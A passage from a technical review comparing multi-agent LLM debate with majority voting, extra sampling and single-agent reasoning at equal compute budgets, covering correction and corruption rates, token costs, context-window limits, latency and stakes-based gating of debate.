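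The gains were small, however. The three-way rule beat whichever was better, always voting or always debating, by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, and both differences could be due to chance. A perfect gate would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points.

The balance also shifts with the model's accuracy. If debate corrects a wrong answer with probability q and corrupts a right one with probability r, it lowers accuracy whenever the starting accuracy is above

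q / (q + r).

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives this limit for agents whose rates of correction and corruption stay constant. In the GSM8K example, the correction rate q is 67 per cent and the corruption rate r is 20 per cent, so the limit is 77 per cent. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of a model that already gets 80 per cent right. A better model would probably have different rates, so a developer needs to measure them again after changing models.

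### Why the savings can disappear

Papers on gated debate often report how many tokens they save compared with debating every question. That is an easy comparison to win, because ungated debate is so expensive. *PACE* converts its price into independent answers. For K agents and T rounds, counting the independent answers as one round, a debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers if each agent reads only its peers' latest replies. Here r is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With a 100-token question and 200-token replies, r is two thirds. A debate among three agents then costs as much as 10 independent answers with one exchange and 17 with two.

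Suppose a gate collects three answers to each question and starts the one-exchange debate on the 30 per cent of questions where they differ. It uses an average of 3 + 0.3 × 7, or 5.1, answers per question, about half as many as always debating. A vote over five answers uses slightly fewer, so if it is just as accurate, the gate saves no computation compared with the simplest alternative.

Reported accuracy gains also depend on the baseline. In tests by Choi and colleagues across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy, debate among five agents 71.5 and a vote over the five agents' first answers 74.7. Debate seems to add 4.5 points over a single answer, but it scores about three points lower than the vote, which uses only answers the debate has already generated.

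A developer can also use voting, drawing more samples only when the first few disagree. This is the most direct alternative to debate triggered by disagreement because it uses the same trigger. Hu and colleagues did not compare their three-way rule with a vote over more samples, whether or not disagreement triggered the extra samples.

### Debate against more samples

The broadest equal-budget test, by Ferreira and colleagues in September 2026, compared debate with nine independent samples. The table gives averages over 23 open-weight models.

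| Task | Single answer (%) | Debate (%) | Nine samples (%) | Debate's tokens, as a multiple of nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 3.8 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 4.1 |

The first four rows give accuracy, with a majority vote combining the nine samples. The difference between debate and voting is statistically clear only on CommonsenseQA. The last row gives the share of checkable claims that a reference article supported. Sampling's lead in that row is partly an artefact, because the score pooled claims from nine biographies for sampling and three for debate.

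Mixing models did not generally make debate more accurate than voting. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.0 point less than a vote over nine samples from the same models. Debate clearly beat the vote in one arrangement, which had five agents built on four models, with the weakest model used twice. The gain was 2.8 points on MMLU, and debate did not beat the vote on the other tasks.

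Ferreira and colleagues also found two technical faults that could have determined which method scored higher. Some debates overflowed the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, and the agents returned empty answers. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, but the gap almost vanished when they reran the affected tests with larger windows. On GPQA, a limit on reasoning length cut off independent answers more often than debate answers. Debate led by 3.2 points with that limit in place, but trailed by 0.6 after they raised it.

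*PACE* audits nine earlier studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. Of 123 results in which such a system beat a single answer, 53 became ties or losses when the baseline used several samples instead. On average, the systems scored 4.2 points below sampled or budget-matched baselines. Six of the nine studies were designed to test sceptical claims, so this average does not represent the whole literature. In a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.5 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens, with a margin of error of about five points.

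*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich and colleagues, 2026) reports the main contrary result. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best accuracy was 68.7 per cent for self-consistency, 70.0 for debate and 71.4 for a *mixture of agents*, in which several models answer and further layers of models rewrite the answers. Debate was more efficient than self-consistency only when it had more agents than rounds. The best mixture combined five models, so some of its lead may come from the extra models rather than the exchange. Comparing it with a vote over the same five models would separate the two effects.

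Another reason for the conflicting results may be the limit each study sets. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give each agent a fixed window for both reading and reasoning. An agent in a group of n has

W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for reasoning, where W is the window, q the question, c a small overhead and m the length of a peer's message. With a 1,000-token window, a 100-token question and 200-token messages, an agent in a group of five has less than 100 tokens left, while an agent answering alone has nearly 900. Across five open-weight models and four tasks, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93 per cent of 980 settings. Its lead was largest with small windows and nearly disappeared with large ones. Wunderlich and colleagues did not make the agents share a window, which favours debate.

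Debate can nearly fill even a large context window. In Ferreira and colleagues' GPQA tests, three agents with long reasoning produced prompts of at least 100,000 tokens by the third round, close to the 131,000-token limit.

### Choosing the best draft

Voting does not work for long written answers, but a model can read several drafts and pick one. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this method with debate on 270 questions. Five small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote a draft. In the baseline, GPT-4o chose the best one. In the debate, five agents defended one draft each, and GPT-4o chose after reading their arguments.

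The baseline won 82.5 per cent of the time and debate 13.8 per cent, with two other methods winning the rest. Debate used 15,884 tokens per question and the baseline 6,400. When the drafts disagreed most, the baseline still won 71.3 per cent of the time and debate 15.1 per cent, so using this form of debate only when drafts disagreed would not have made it better than the baseline.

The size of the gap is misleading, though, because GPT-4o also judged the final answers, which gave a large advantage to the draft it had already picked as the best. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers instead, it agreed with only 68.4 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts. The win rates also add up to about 100 across all four methods, so they are not head-to-head results, and they measure a judge's preference rather than accuracy. The token counts are firmer evidence that debate has to improve the choice substantially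 to justify the extra tokens.

### Reconsidering, reasoning longer or using a better model

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* and *The Cost of Consensus*, asking agents to reconsider alone worked at least as well as debate and used less computation. But Wunderlich and colleagues found that *self-refinement*, in which one model repeatedly revises its own draft, was less accurate than a single answer. Nguyen, Gupta and Le also found that it deteriorated faster than debate over more rounds. Voting may explain the difference, since the successful versions combined the answers of five or ten agents that had reconsidered separately, while self-refinement follows a single draft.

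*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested longer reasoning by a single agent instead. The agent had the same limit on reasoning tokens as a whole debate, in which two agents answered and criticised each other before a final model call combined the results. The table averages accuracy over four models and two tests that require combining several facts.

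| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

On average, debate outscored a single agent only at the limit of 100 tokens, but at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens the two Gemini models did at least as well in debate as alone. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 per cent on MuSiQue in debate and 41.9 per cent alone. Part of debate's lead could come from extra reasoning, because a single Gemini agent often stopped well short of the limit. When prompted to analyse the question at greater length, the single agent scored 45.5 per cent.

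Switching to a better model can raise accuracy more than debate or voting. In Ferreira and colleagues' MMLU test, Granite 4.1 8B scored 67 per cent alone, 77 in debate and 82 with a vote over nine samples. Qwen3.5-9B, which is about the same size, scored 85 with a single answer. Qwen writes much longer reasoning, so its answer may take as much computation as several of Granite's, but a developer should still compare a better model's single answer with a debate before building one.

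None of these equal-budget studies tested debate on the strongest models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because frontier models already score so highly on standard tests that debate has little left to correct. Harder tasks could leave more errors for debate to correct, and stronger models might also argue better.

### When agents hold different facts

Tran and Kiela prove that when every agent has the same material, their messages give an ideal reader of that material no new information about the answer. Real models overlook things, so a message may still help, but the case for exchanging messages is much stronger when each agent knows something the others do not.

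He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. They calculated how many independent answers each group's written tokens could have produced, and how often at least one of those answers would be right. No method that picks among independent answers can beat that figure. When every agent saw the full question, debate among Qwen3.5-9B agents did not beat a vote using the same amount of computation on any of six benchmarks. On GPQA, debate among four copies of the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.9 per cent but did not clearly beat even a single agent.

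The results changed on HiddenBench, where each of four Qwen3.8-27B agents held some of the facts and the facts they all shared pointed to a wrong answer.

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy (%) | Equivalent number of independent answers | At least one of those right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8 | 8.8 | 70.3 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84.1 | 11.1 | 73.2 |
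| Only their own facts | 95.9 | 6.2 | 64.9 |

Agents did better when they shared facts than when they debated conclusions, and they used less computation. But a single agent with all the facts and the same computation budget scored 94.2 per cent, so a developer who can put everything in one prompt has little need for agents to exchange facts. Smaller models may fail to pool their facts. In a similar test in *PACE*, debate among Llama 3.1 8B agents scored 18.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent.

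When information may be split among agents, the rule for triggering debate should therefore check whether they have different sources, because this cannot be inferred from a count of their answers. If their sources differ, the system should first share them among the agents.

### Delay and the price of reading

Total token counts overstate the price of debate when input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, as they are on many commercial services. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, debate used about ten times as many input tokens as nine-sample voting but only 6 per cent more output tokens. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, debate costs roughly 1.7 times as much as voting, although it uses 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Reusing stored computation for text the model has already read could reduce the difference further.

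Delay is harder to reduce than computation. Independent calls can run at the same time, so a vote takes about as long as its slowest answer. In a debate with two exchanges, each agent has to produce three answers in sequence. If each answer takes 10 seconds, a gated system responds in 10 seconds when it skips the debate and 30 seconds when it doesn't. If 30 per cent of questions go to debate, the average wait is 16 seconds, but users who ask those questions still wait 30. For developers with a strict time limit, the slowest answers matter more than the average.

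### Gating on stakes and budget

A gate based only on uncertainty treats a trivia question and a medical decision alike. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes making checks depend on the type of claim and how the system will use it. It requires an agent to record the claim, the evidence the claim needs, any missing evidence and a verdict before saving a memory or carrying out a plan.

In the proposal's example, a model predicts with high confidence that a flood-rescue plan will succeed, but its own scores indicate that the situation is unfamiliar. The system holds the plan, requests a drone observation and then approves a different route. The proposal also includes a debate stage, stopping rules and a cost model. The flood case is only an illustration, and the paper reports no performance results.

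A budget can also apply within a debate. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) limits the computation with Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a rule for stopping once the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough.

A system with a fixed token budget can rank questions by multiplying the cost of an error by the expected change in the chance of a right answer, then dividing by the tokens a debate would use. It debates the highest-ranked questions first and continues until the budget runs out. Suppose an error on one question costs $100 and debate should raise the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points. That debate is worth $2. If an error on another question costs $1 and debate should raise the chance by 30 points, that debate is worth only 30 cents, although it is far more likely to correct an error.

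If debate would instead lower the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points on the $100 question, it loses $2 on average before counting the cost of tokens. A gate that sends every high-stakes question to debate could do the most damage where errors cost the most. To avoid this, a developer needs to know debate's correction and corruption rates on those questions, but high-stakes cases with known answers are often scarce.
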